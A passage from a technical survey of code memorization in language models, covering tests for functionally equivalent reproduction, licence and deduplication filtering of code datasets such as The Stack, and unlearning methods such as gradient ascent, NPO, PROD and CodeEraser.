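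Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced with equivalent behaviour but different text had, on average, 83 semantic duplicates and fewer than one textual near-duplicate. Functions that it reproduced neither in text nor in behaviour had about 14 semantic duplicates. In all five languages, a regression using both counts found that textual duplicates predicted textual copying and semantic duplicates predicted equivalent behaviour in different text. The data contained semantic duplicates of the commission function, which used much the same rates but arranged the code differently.

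Meeus and colleagues conclude that developers probably need to remove semantic duplicates as well as textual ones. That is plausible, but the regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts every equivalent rewrite by the target model, including those that the reference model could also produce. A task that hundreds of programmers have coded is probably easy or familiar, so a model may solve it without remembering any of their versions. The number of semantic duplicates is also only a modest predictor of which functions the model rewrites. Given one function that the model had rewritten and one that it hadn't, the count would rank the rewritten one higher 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 87% to 93% when the number of textual duplicates is used to predict textual copying.

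### A cheaper judge

An agent that takes two minutes or more per function would need weeks of computing to check a large codebase. Meeus and colleagues tried faster measures on 4,510 Python functions for which they already had execution results. The best was to have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read both functions in each pair and score their equivalence. It identified 68% of the equivalent pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the non-equivalent ones. Textual measures identified 26% to 29% at the same false-positive rate.

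Only 89 of the 4,510 pairs were equivalent, so even a 1% error rate would produce many false alarms. The judge would find about 61 of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flag about 44 others, making roughly two in five of its alarms false. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on so few equivalent pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 78%. In the other collections, the researchers tried only an older model, Llama 3.3, as the judge, and its best results were between 26% and 41%. A judge of this quality could narrow down the functions that an agent should run, but it couldn't replace the agent.

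### The imperfect reference model

Meeus and colleagues list several limits. Equivalence comes in degrees, and a version that reproduces half of a pricing rule may still reveal something valuable. A small bug or a different output format can also hide a leak. The agents are also not perfectly consistent. When the researchers repeated the tests with other agents, the scores had correlations of 0.74 to 0.79.

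The main difficulty is that the reference models are earlier checkpoints, which lack a whole stage of training and not just one function. Some had already seen part of the code, which makes the count too low. The missing stage may also have made the target a better programmer, which would make the count too high. StarCoder's extra training was entirely in Python, so it should write better Python than StarCoderBase, including functions it had never seen. A set of unseen functions, like the one Xu and colleagues used for licensed code, would show how often better programming alone lets a target succeed where its reference fails.

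The published figures for C give a rough idea of how large such effects could be. OLMo-3-32B, the target, wrote an equivalent function in 8.1% of the conclusive C cases and its reference did so in 6.3%, a difference of 1.8 points. Yet the functionally memorized share was 3.4%, which implies that in at least 1.6% of cases the reference succeeded and the target failed. The reference never saw the data in question, so memorizing it cannot explain those successes. Two versions of a model can diverge at an early token and produce different programs. Some of the 3.4% probably arose in the same way, although the excess over 1.6% is consistent with a real effect of exposure.

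### Tests can only sample behaviour

Even a perfect reference model would leave the question of whether two functions are really equivalent. No program can answer it for every pair. Suppose that someone had written a universal equivalence checker. Take any program P, and build this function around it:

```python
def slow_fee(city, weight_kg):
    run(P)   # discard whatever P produces
    return delivery_fee(city, weight_kg)
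```

`slow_fee` returns the same fees as `delivery_fee` if P eventually stops, and returns nothing if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program P ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do in every case. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951 to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

This rules out a universal method, but not proofs about particular programs. A reader can verify that the Type IV version of the fee function is equivalent to the original, since it has only three cities and one line of arithmetic. For longer functions, tests are usually the only practical option. A single differing output proves that two functions are not equivalent, but matching outputs prove only that they agree on the inputs tested. If the delivery company's function added a surcharge above 100 kg, none of the ten parcels in the worked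 example would reveal it. The 80% coverage rule reduces this risk, because a surcharge usually has its own line, but it still allows one line in five to go untested.

In these results, "functionally equivalent" therefore means "matched on at least 80% of about ten inputs that an AI agent chose". This is reasonable for estimating a rate across thousands of functions, but a developer would need much more evidence to certify that a model has forgotten one particular function.

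### A competent programmer can write it too

Suppose a customer asks a programmer for a function that charges 35p a kilo, plus £2.40 for Leeds, £3.15 for Hull or £1.85 for York. Any competent programmer will write one equivalent to the delivery company's original function without having seen it. So will a competent code model, even if its developer has removed every trace of the original. Equivalent output therefore doesn't prove that a model retains the original code.

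The same argument limits what a developer can sensibly demand. HumanEval itself tests for equivalence, because a model passes a task if its code behaves like a correct solution on the tests. If a model were forbidden to produce anything equivalent to the code in its forget set, it would have to fail whenever a user accurately described a function in that set. If the set contained a sorting routine, the model would have to be unable to write code that sorts. Programming competence includes the ability to rebuild a program from a description, so no method can remove that ability and leave competence intact.

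A developer can demand that the model not supply the description. In the example, the customer provided the three prices, but in the test by Meeus and colleagues, the model produced the Bulgarian commission rates without being given them. It is useful to ask which parts of the behaviour came from the prompt, which parts any competent programmer would add, and what remains.

One of the study's examples is a rate limiter, a function that stops users from sending too many requests. It uses a standard algorithm in which an allowance refills over time up to a cap, and each request uses up one unit. OLMo-3-32B wrote it correctly, while the reference model subtracted the refill instead of adding it and left out the cap. This meets the three conditions for functional memorization. But the function contains no secret number or unusual choice, and a somewhat better reference model would probably have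 written it too.

But programming skill doesn't help a model guess arbitrary details. If the delivery price for each of the three cities could be any multiple of 5p from £1 to £5, there would be 81 possible prices per city, and a blind guess would have a 1 in 531,441 chance of getting all three right. When a model produces the commission function's twelve rates from its first line, its training data must have included them.

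### Where the arbitrary details came from

The model could have learned the rates from a source other than that file. The same twelve rates, with the same sales thresholds, appear in СофтУни's *По-сложни проверки* ("More complex conditions"), a set of slides from a Bulgarian beginners' programming course. The commission function is an exercise for students, which would explain why the training data contained several rearranged versions of it.

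At least two more of the study's nine examples of functional memorization are public exercises. One function decides whether a driver gets no ticket, a small ticket or a big ticket for speeding, with limits at 60 and 80 that rise by 5 on the driver's birthday. These are exactly the rules of *caught_speeding*, an exercise on the programming practice site CodingBat. Another function decides whether a cinema clerk who starts without cash can give everyone change for a $25 ticket, as in the Codewars exercise *Vasya*. The language model that selected the functions had instructions to reject such exercises but evidently missed some.

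In the cinema exercise, people also rebuild a program from its description. Kostan's solution, *Source code for kyu_6.vasya_clerk.tickets*, keeps the clerk's banknotes in a list and deletes the ones handed out as change. The Java function in OLMo's training data tracks change with a `switch` statement, and OLMo's version keeps a count of each kind of note. Kostan had the rules, while OLMo had only a first line that mentioned tickets and people in a line. OLMo's version still matched the training function on all 11 inputs, despite a BLEU score of 0.05. It had learned the rules of the exercise, perhaps from the training function, someone else's solution or the exercise text.

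The evidence for memory still holds despite these origins, because the model recalled arbitrary numbers without copying the code around them. But the origins weaken the study's claim that any leak of a selected function would be a real violation of somebody's intellectual property, and they make it harder to attribute the behaviour to one file. A model retrained without the sampled commission function might well write the same table from the other versions, and then the original model would have nothing to forget by the reference-model standard.

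The measured rates may overstate the risk to truly confidential code. Functional memorization was associated with code that had dozens of semantic duplicates. A pricing rule from one company's private repository would normally have few, because nobody outside the company has written another version.

### Copyright, secrets and flaws call for different tests

A developer who worries about copyright can usually accept a Type IV clone, which copies only behaviour. The difficult cases are Types II and III, which change names or some statements but keep the expression. Infringement doesn't require word-for-word copying, as Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) point out for literary works under EU law in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. A copyright test that flags every equivalent function would produce many false alarms, while one that uses a BLEU threshold of 0.75 could miss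 a thoroughly renamed copy.

The wording of code hardly matters for a trade secret. If the delivery company's prices were confidential, a competitor who obtained them from a model would have everything of value in the function, even if the model had written it in another programming language. The right test is to give the model a prompt that omits the prices and check whether they appear in its output. A full execution test may be too strict, because a model that printed the correct price list but then made an arithmetic mistake could fail on every input.

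Security flaws also survive rewriting. The database query from the first section remains open to attack if a model renames its variables or joins the strings differently. But an ordinary equivalence test is poorly suited to finding the flaw. Suppose a tester runs the vulnerable query and a safe prepared statement on ten names and compares the rows they return. The two agree on nine ordinary names. The tenth is `' OR '1'='1`, for which the vulnerable version returns everybody's orders and the safe one returns nothing. The score is 0.9, so the test would treat the repaired code as equivalent to the flawed code. If the tester instead compared the commands sent to the database, as the agents in the Meta and Imperial study did, the two versions would differ on all ten names, but so would two vulnerable versions that spaced the command differently. A test for the flaw has to include the attack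 and base its result on that input alone.

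## Filtering code before training

A model can't memorize a file that was never in its training data, so the most direct remedy is to remove the file before training. This is difficult because a dataset can hold hundreds of millions of files, with poor records of who wrote them and on what terms. The best-documented attempt is The Stack, a collection of source code from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. BigCode released the first version in 2022 and the second in 2024, and trained the StarCoder and StarCoder2 models on them. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the second version the current industry standard.

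### Finding the licence

For the first version of *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories. The owners of 26 million had recorded a licence through GitHub's website. For the rest, the researchers ran a detector that searches a repository for licence texts and gives each guess a confidence score. They classed a repository as permissive only if every licence they found in it was permissive.

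About 82% of the repositories had no detected licence. The filter excluded their code because copyright law reserves all rights by default, even when code is public. Across 30 popular languages, filtering reduced the code from 29.6 terabytes to 3.1. Copyleft code probably accounts for little of that loss, as even the most common GPL label applied to only 0.4% of repositories. The filter kept 44% of the Go code, 26% of the Python and about 1% of the SQL.

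Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, built the second version of The Stack differently, starting from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and assigning licences to individual files. For the 97% of repositories with no recorded licence, they ran a detector on licence files and READMEs and applied the result to every file under the same folder. They excluded copyleft and commercial licences but kept files with no licence, so the dataset is not purely permissive.

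A repository's licence file may not list every licence that applies to the code inside. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, cite an earlier study of GitHub projects in which the main licence failed to reflect all the licences inside the project about half the time. Many programmers also put a licence notice in a comment at the top of each source file, and this header may remain when someone copies the file into a repository with another licence. Searching the headers for licence names is an extra check that takes little effort.

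### Opt-outs

BigCode lets programmers search The Stack for their repositories and ask for their removal. Once they prove that they control a GitHub account, BigCode leaves that account's repositories out of the next version. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that nine people had opted out by the first deadline in October 2022. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports 44 by the time BigCode prepared the data for the first StarCoder model. For the second version, requests from 91 users and organisations removed 22,066 of more than 500 million files. Most programmers had probably never heard of the dataset, though some may have been happy to take part.

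The opt-out procedure removes the objector's own repositories but not other people's copies of them, and it doesn't change older versions of the dataset already in circulation. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, lists among its data a collection derived from version 1.2 of The Stack, which includes opt-outs up to 9 February 2023. Someone who opted out a month later could still have code in a dataset that developers were using three years afterwards.

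### Removing near-duplicates

Programmers copy files so often that only about a tenth of the 51.8 billion files in Kocetkov and colleagues' repositories were distinct. Exact copies are easy to find, because identical files produce identical hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. To find near-duplicates, the researchers used the Jaccard similarity of two files:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

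A and B are the sets of words, or of short word sequences, in the two files. The fraction divides the number of items the files share by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of files in a large dataset this way would take far too long, so the researchers used MinHash. A program assigns a pseudo-random number to each item in a set and keeps the smallest. The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches across 256 different numberings is a good estimate of it, and the program needs to keep only 256 numbers per file. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, near-duplicates made up 38.6% of the permissive files and more than half of their volume.

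Lozhkov and colleagues compared sequences of five words and lowered the threshold to 0.7. Suppose one file contains only the delivery company's fee function. If the program splits the text at punctuation but not at underscores, the file has 22 words and therefore 18 five-word sequences. The Type II clone, which has new names, shares only the five sequences inside the price list. The two files contain 31 different sequences in total, so their similarity is 5/31, or 0.16, and both would stay in the dataset. The Type IV clone shares no sequence with the original. Even the Type I clone, which adds one comment, has a similarity of only 14/27, or 0.52, though a single comment would make almost no difference in a file of several hundred lines.

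Semantic deduplication would catch more of these copies by comparing embeddings, and Meeus and colleagues recommend it because the functions that OLMo reproduced in different words tended to have many semantic duplicates. It could also remove more useful code. A model learns very little from a near-identical copy of a sorting routine, but it may learn something from a routine that sorts in another way. Embeddings also reflect a function's general purpose better than its particular constants, so a filter might keep the delivery company's prices and discard another firm's unrelated fee table. Kocetkov and colleagues found that deduplication improved their models' scores, but they tested only textual deduplication, and the result may not hold for semantic deduplication.

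Even after deduplication, a model can train on the same file more than once. The StarCoder2 models, for example, went through their data about five times. A strict licence filter leaves less data, so developers may be tempted to repeat it more. Because models memorize repeated code best, a stricter filter could lead a model to memorize more of the permissive code that remains.

### Secrets, malware and known flaws

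The next step is to look for content that is dangerous under any licence. BigCode trained a detector for names, email addresses, passwords and access keys on 12,000 files in which people had marked 22,950 examples, then used it to redact these details from the code. Lozhkov and colleagues also ran an antivirus program and removed 59,442 of 654 million files as a result. Antivirus software recognizes known malicious programs, not programming mistakes, so it would miss the vulnerable database query from the first section.

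Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for bugs that programmers had already fixed. They used World of Code, an index of the version histories of nearly all public projects, to find later versions of the files in The Stack v2, even in other repositories. They then searched the commit messages for CVE numbers. In a heavily deduplicated version of the dataset, which has 87 million files, 19,944 files had a later version whose commit message cited a CVE number. These messages cited 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

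That is about one file in 4,400. The true share of vulnerable files must be much higher, because many flaws never receive a CVE number and many repairs don't mention one. However, a change that repairs a vulnerability may also touch files that never had it. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing old files with their newer versions, which would keep most of the useful code. But they didn't train a model on the repaired data, so their study doesn't show whether such a model would write safer programs.

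Kocetkov and colleagues warned that people could use a model trained on ransomware or other malware to build harmful programs. Filtering out malware may not prevent this, because hacking relies heavily on reading code, finding mistakes and trying things out, and a model can learn all of these from ordinary programming material.

### Copies under the wrong licence

Kocetkov and colleagues kept a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. They had a good reason, because this rule keeps MIT files that someone has copied into a GPL project. But if a student copied the delivery company's GPL file into her own repository, deleted the notice and added an MIT licence, the rule would keep her copy too, despite the GPL original. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) call this problem "license laundering" in *The Common Pile v0.1*.

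Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, looked for code under the GPL or the related AGPL in six public datasets with 514 million code files. They collected up to 10,000 GitHub repositories per programming language under these licences and counted the dataset files identical to a file in this collection. They also searched the comment at the top of each dataset file for the names of the licences.

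| Dataset | Selected by licence? | Identical to a file in a copyleft repository | Copyleft notice at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 6.14% | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 22.80% | 4.56% |
| CodeParrot | No | 14.34% | 15.21% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 4.81% | 6.56% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.24% | 3.97% |

The last column suggests that licence filters work fairly well on code that still carries its notice. The identical files are harder to interpret. A programmer may lawfully put an MIT file into a GPL project, and that file would count as a match, so 6.14% isn't the share of The Stack that violates a licence. The figure could also understate the overlap, because Katzy and colleagues sampled a limited number of repositories and a single changed space prevented a match.

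Another 11 million opening comments appeared to restrict copying without naming a copyleft licence. That figure is probably inflated, because one of the phrases used to search for them, "following conditions are met", is part of the standard text of the permissive BSD licences.

To trace who copied from whom, Jahanshahi and Mockus found the project with the earliest recorded copy of each file in The Stack v2 and compared it with the project that the dataset names as the source. Of the dataset's 583 million files, 90 million occurred in more than one project, and for 67% of those, the earliest copy was not in the named project.

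Most of these errors had no effect on the licence category. But about 1.0 million files that The Stack lists as permissive, and 1.9 million that it lists as having no licence, came from projects with restrictive licences. Together these files make up 0.5% of the dataset. Another 10.3 million files listed as permissive came from projects with no licence. The method also has weaknesses, since the earliest public copy may not be the original and a project's licence may not cover every file.

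One study searched headers and the other traced origins, each on a different version of The Stack. Both suggest a contamination rate between 0.5% and 1%, which still amounts to two or three million files.

Jahanshahi and colleagues later studied copying across open-source software. They found about 1.8 billion pairs of projects in which one had copied at least one file from the other. In 212 million of these pairs, the projects shared ten or more files. Of those, 39% carried a high risk of breaking a licence, even when the researchers assumed the least risky combination of the two projects' licences. In the largest high-risk group, neither project had a licence, so the 39% mostly reflects missing permission rather than GPL code labelled as MIT.

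The study shows why a repository's licence is weak evidence about the files inside it, though it doesn't measure training sets. Ordinary compliance tools wouldn't help much, because they read a project's list of declared dependencies, and only 2.4% of a sample of 57,341 high-risk pairs had such a link. Tracing each file to its earliest copy is a better check, but it depends on identical contents. If the student had also renamed a variable, the trace would have stopped at her repository.

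### Openly licensed models of 2025 and 2026

Newer projects have extended licence filtering from code to the rest of a model's training data. Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and code from 30 sources. They rejected several popular collections because they couldn't be confident that the copyright holders had supplied the licence information. For code, however, they took the openly licensed part of The Stack v2 and relied on BigCode's licence detection, so the dataset probably contains some of the mislabelled files that Jahanshahi and Mockus found. They trained two models on the Common Pile, both called Comma and each with 7 billion weights.

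A group of Swiss public institutions has taken a similar approach with a much larger model. Many websites now use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the model's developers applied these opt-outs retroactively, removing the sites' pages even from collections made before the block. They also trained the model in a way that suppresses verbatim memorization. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe the October 2026 successor, which comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. Its developers kept the opt-out policy and excluded material with restrictive licences.

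### What filtering costs

Kocetkov and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a licence filter affects programming ability. They trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on different selections of Python code. Each model processed the same number of tokens, about 236 billion. The table gives the models' pass@1 scores.

| Python training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All licences | 13.1% | 17.4% |
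| All licences, near-duplicates removed | 16.6% | 23.0% |
| Permissive only | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Permissive only, near-duplicates removed | 13.9% | 15.9% |

The researchers emphasized that a model trained only on permissively licensed code could match two earlier models of similar size, Codex and CodeGen, which had scored 13.2% and 12.8% on HumanEval. This was a useful result in 2022. But with near-duplicates removed, the permissive model scored 2.7 points lower on HumanEval and 7 points lower on MBPP than the model trained on all the code. The researchers later found that the training data included some benchmark problems. When they removed these and trained again, the gap on HumanEval grew to 4.4 points.

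The licence itself may not be the cause. Before deduplication, the full dataset had 738 gigabytes of Python code and the permissively licensed part had 191, so the permissive models were trained on less varied code and repeated the same files more often. The researchers didn't train a model on a random sample of all the code, cut to the size of the permissive set, which would have separated the effect of licence from the effect of size. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much performance would drop if only copyleft code were removed, since most of the excluded repositories had no licence. Lozhkov and colleagues left copyleft code out partly because there was relatively little of it, which suggests that removing it alone would cause a much smaller loss.

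Later results show that models trained on filtered code can compete with others, but they don't isolate the effect of licences either. StarCoder2-15B matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, which is more than twice its size and was trained on undisclosed data. Comma, trained on 1 trillion tokens, did much better on HumanEval and MBPP than older models of the same size trained on as much data, such as the first Llama. A large part of Comma's data was code, and its developers had selected well-documented examples, so the proportion and quality of the code probably explain the advantage. Qwen3 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most benchmarks, but these two models also differ in far more than the licences of their data.

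*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison because it trained identical models on different datasets, three of them permissively licensed, although it tested general language ability and not programming. Two of the three, including Comma's, gave worse results than every curated dataset with mixed or unspecified licences. The third, MixtureVitae, came close to one of those datasets on average, mainly because of two tasks that reward training on instruction-like text. On the other nine tasks it trailed by 0.59 to 0.64. The report concludes that licence status alone doesn't predict performance, and that the mixture, filtering and amount of data all matter.

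None of these comparisons involves frontier models. Comma has 7 billion weights, and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. Measuring how much the licence policy reduced that Apertus model's performance would require training a second model in the same way on unfiltered data, which would roughly double the training cost. The small experiments suggest a modest loss of programming ability when a filter removes most of the available code, but it would be rash to apply their percentages to a model hundreds of times larger.

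### What filtering cannot reach

Filtering affects only models that a developer has yet to train. To produce a StarCoder2-15B that had never seen a particular file, its developers would have to repeat the original training, which Lozhkov and colleagues estimate took about 3.9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The same limit applies to Apertus 1.5, whose developers continued training the Apertus 1.0 models instead of starting again. If a website opted out between the two releases, they could exclude its pages from the new data, but the weights already contained whatever the older model had learned from them.

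Code can also enter a dataset by routes that the filter doesn't cover. Lozhkov and colleagues applied opt-outs to repositories, bug reports and proposed changes, but not to software documentation, Stack Overflow answers or a group of small curated datasets. One of those datasets contains more than 200,000 examples made by automatically translating Python functions into Lua, Racket and OCaml and checking the results with tests. If a programmer who wrote one of the Python functions opted out, the translation would stay in the dataset, even though it is meant to do the same thing as the original.

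Output from other models creates a similar gap. A developer could remove every copy of the fee function, then train on programs written by an older model that had memorized it. The three prices could then return in code with no repository history, no licence and no text in common with the original. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text generated by models that had trained on unlicensed data, partly because nobody has settled what licence such text can carry. That policy excludes training data that other developers can still use.

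Even a model trained only on permissive code can reproduce that code without the notice its licence requires. To help users find such copies, Li and colleagues released StarCoder with a tool that checks whether generated code may come from the training set and searches for its source. If someone has independently written the delivery company's pricing method and published it under the MIT licence, a licence filter will rightly keep it. The model can learn the method lawfully from that code, so testing its behaviour alone couldn't show whether the filter had missed the company's file.

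## Unlearning by changing the model's weights

If the delivery company complains after a model's release, it is too late to filter the file out of the training data, and retraining the model without it would take a great deal of computing time to resolve one complaint. Chu and colleagues cite an estimate that retraining a language model takes 900 to 1,800 days on an A100, a graphics processor widely used in AI, while unlearning takes about a minute and a half.

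Most unlearning methods are a short extra round of training. The developer runs the model on the forget set, computes a loss that falls as the model moves away from that code, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that most of these methods only make a model less likely to output the data, and that none reliably matches a model retrained without it. The information may still be in the weights, so further training, or rounding the weights to save memory, might bring the code back.

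### Gradient ascent

The simplest method runs training backwards. In ordinary training, a computer calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and takes a small step in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of L(file)

L is the loss and η is the step size. Gradient ascent replaces the minus sign with a plus, so each step raises the loss, which makes the file less probable.

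Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Each step changes the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability, p, by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The steps shrink in ordinary training, which raises p towards 1, but grow in gradient ascent, which lowers p towards 0. They grow from 0.30 units when p is 0.70 to 0.99 units when p is 0.01. The token's loss, −log p, has no upper limit, so training can go on changing the weights long after the model has stopped reproducing the code.

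Gradient ascent also lowers the probability of every token in the file. The fee function has 35 Python tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. Only seven of them, the three cities and the four rates, contain the company's data. Most of the others are brackets, commas, operators, keywords and ordinary variable names. Gradient ascent makes `return` less likely after the line that calculates `base`, but the weights it changes also help the model write `return` in thousands of other functions. The model could in principle learn to avoid `return` only in this context, but the loss doesn't penalize damage elsewhere. Shan and colleagues describe the same problem for larger patterns that the forget set shares with other programs, such as a loop or a chain of conditions.

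### Preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the pressure fade. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives to the forget code, and P₀ the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Then, for each piece of code:

NPO loss = −log σ(−β × log(P / P₀))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. Papers usually call the frozen copy the "reference model", but it has learned the forget set, so it isn't a reference model in the sense used so far.

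At the start P equals P₀. As P falls, the loss approaches zero and there is less and less to gain from lowering P further. Relative to its initial strength, the push is

2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = P / P₀

Suppose a function has 200 tokens, β is 0.1, and the probability of every token has fallen by a fifth. Then r^β is 0.8^20, or about 0.012, and the push has dropped to about 2% of its initial strength. Even a fall of a fifth per token can change the model's output, because under greedy decoding the output changes as soon as one token is no longer the most probable choice.

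NPO still gives the model no indication of what to write instead. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train models on people's preferences, adds an alternative. If A is the probability of the alternative and A₀ its probability under the frozen copy, then:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(A / A₀) − log(P / P₀)])

The loss falls when the alternative becomes more likely, the forget code becomes less likely, or both. The choice of alternative matters a great deal. Early unlearning work often used a stock reply such as "I don't know", which may be a sensible answer to a question about a private person but is a poor continuation of a half-written program.

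### What the early methods did to code models

Jiang and colleagues tested four methods on the code model CodeLlama-7B: gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and FLAT, another method that trains towards a stock reply. They gave the model the first half of each forgotten file and calculated forget quality as 1 minus the BLEU score of its continuation. All four methods reached a forget quality of about 90%, but the models lost more than 60% of their programming ability, as measured on HumanEval.

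Some of the resulting models refused to write code. Others repeated line breaks or a special marker from training, or wrote programs with broken syntax. Jiang and colleagues think code is especially sensitive to this kind of damage because its syntax is strict and the parts of a program depend precisely on one another. A person can still understand a paragraph with a wrong word in it, but one missing bracket can stop a whole program from running.

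Part of the loss probably comes from the experimental set-up. Jiang and colleagues chose each method's step size by how well it made the model forget, without considering programming ability, and none of the four methods used a retain set. But Shan and colleagues later compared fourteen methods, many of which used a retain set, and also found that several substantially reduced programming ability while cutting reproduction.

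### PROD

Jiang and colleagues' own method, PROD, trains the model towards a target probability for every possible next token at each position, instead of only lowering the probability of one token. Suppose the model has read the fee function as far as `"Hull":` and gives five candidates for the next token, with 3.15 as the token to forget. The candidates are invented, and each price counts as a single token for simplicity.

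| Candidate | Original probability | After removing 3.15 | After cutting the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| `3.15` | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| `3.00` | 0.18 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| `2.50` | 0.09 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| `4.00` | 0.02 | 0.067 | 0 |
| `None` | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0 |

PROD sets the probability of the candidate `3.15` to zero. The other four probabilities add up to 0.30, so it divides each by 0.30 to make the total 1 again. This preserves their proportions but makes unlikely candidates such as `None` more than three times as probable. PROD therefore keeps only the most probable candidates, adding them one by one until their total reaches at least 0.8. The first two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, which total 0.9, so PROD keeps both and divides each by 0.9 to get 0.667 and 0.333.

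PROD removes 3.15 before it cuts the tail, and this order matters. If it cut the tail first, it would keep only 3.15 and 3.00, whose original probabilities add up to 0.88. Removing 3.15 would then leave 3.00 with a probability of 1, and the model would learn that particular replacement.

The last step is ordinary training on these probabilities. At this position, the loss is

PROD loss = −[0.667 × log p(3.00) + 0.333 × log p(2.50)]

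where p is the model's current probability for each candidate. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the table's last column, so training has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent. Jiang and colleagues compute the table once, from the original model. When they recomputed it as the model changed, the output tended to collapse into the most frequent token. PROD also has a setting that penalizes the forgotten token beyond zero, and turning it up made the model collapse as well.

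When the token to be forgotten is a price, the result is close to that of a reference model, which never saw the file and would make up a plausible number. The method works less well for tokens with no good alternative. After `fees[city`, a competent model might give `]` a probability of 0.999. PROD sets this to zero and scales up the tokens that shared the remaining 0.001, so the model trains mostly on poor choices. Any long file contains many such positions, which would help explain why Jiang and colleagues found that programming ability fell further when the code to be forgotten was longer.

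### How well PROD did

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark with three tasks. For copyrighted code, they took 100 random files from The Stack, after rejecting test files, simple examples and templates. For insecure code, they used 1,916 samples from CyberSecEval, a security test collection, which cover eight programming languages and 50 CWE types. For deprecated functions, which are library functions that the library's developers have marked as outdated, they used 3,449 samples from 252 packages.

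For the first two tasks, the researchers trained CodeLlama-7B to memorize the code they would later remove. They made ten passes through the forget set, mixed with about nine times as much other code. This ensures that the model has something to forget, but such a memory may differ from one acquired in normal training, where copies of a function can be spread over many files and months of computation. Removing code memorized through this extra training is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove code memorized in normal training.

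To compare the methods, Jiang and colleagues counted how often a method's result was at least as good as a rival's on both forgetting and HumanEval, and better on one of them. PROD scored 0.418 on copyrighted code, against 0.153 for the best rival, and 0.704 on insecure code, against 0.245. On deprecated functions, it led NPO only narrowly, 0.580 to 0.516.

Another test included only models that kept at least 60% of their original programming score. When the researchers gave the models the openings of files they had been trained to forget, PROD's continuations had a BLEU score of about 0.05 against the originals, while those of every other method scored above 0.3. Three programmers who compared outputs without knowing which method produced them preferred PROD's in 76% to 92% of cases, often because the other method had produced nothing or garbled text.

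These results show that PROD damages a model less than the methods it was compared with, but not that it makes the model forget the right amount, because the score keeps rising as the output gets further from the original file. In Shan and colleagues' experiment, a model that had never trained on the forget set still had a BLEU score of 0.09. If CodeLlama behaves similarly, a model that had never seen the file would have a forget quality of about 90%, and anything near 100% means that the model is avoiding the file. The insecure-code score is half BLEU and half the result of a program that checks for known flaws, so a model could also raise its score by writing the same flaw in different words.

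### Erasing only the secret

Sometimes only a small part of a file is sensitive. In this invented line, it's the access key:

```python
client = connect(host="parcels.example", key="Zk41-q8Wm")
```

Chu and colleagues' method, CodeEraser, applies gradient ascent to the key and ordinary training to the rest of the code, with a placeholder where the key was. In simplified form:

CodeEraser loss = −L(secret) + 0.5 × L(surrounding code) + 0.1 × K

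K compares the original model's predictions with the changed model's. It falls as the predictions diverge on the secret and rises as they diverge on a retain set of other code.

To find the secrets, Chu and colleagues used detect-secrets, a program that searches for patterns typical of email addresses, keys and passwords. It flagged about 18% of the 5.3 million Python files in CodeParrot's training data. The researchers then collected 10,000 strongly memorized samples for each of five models, and in the main experiment made each model forget 32 at a time.

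On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, memorization of the secrets fell by 93.89%, averaged over four measures. The table shows the effect on HumanEval, and its last column averages the results for one, five and ten attempts per problem.

| Method | pass@1 | Share of HumanEval performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.07% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on the whole file | 40.67% | 71.44% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 48.54% | 85.83% |
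| CodeEraser | 61.65% | 99.99% |

The paper's introduction gives CodeEraser's share as 99.00%, but its detailed scores work out to 99.99%. The other models kept between 89% and 102%, so Qwen was one of the better cases. Ability also began to fall when the researchers tried to remove 256 or more samples at once from CodeParrot. Removing all 10,000 would be far outside the tested range.

It's also hard to say whether the secrets are fully gone. Chu and colleagues count a secret as forgotten once the model predicts its tokens no better than it predicts unseen code. Qwen's threshold was 41% of tokens, and after unlearning it predicted only 8% correctly. But CodeGen-350M-Mono still predicted 45% correctly and passed, because its threshold was 49%. Unseen code is full of predictable words and brackets that a random key mostly lacks, so getting nearly half of a key's tokens right could mean that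 the model still remembers much of it. Email addresses, which have predictable endings, may account for some of the score.

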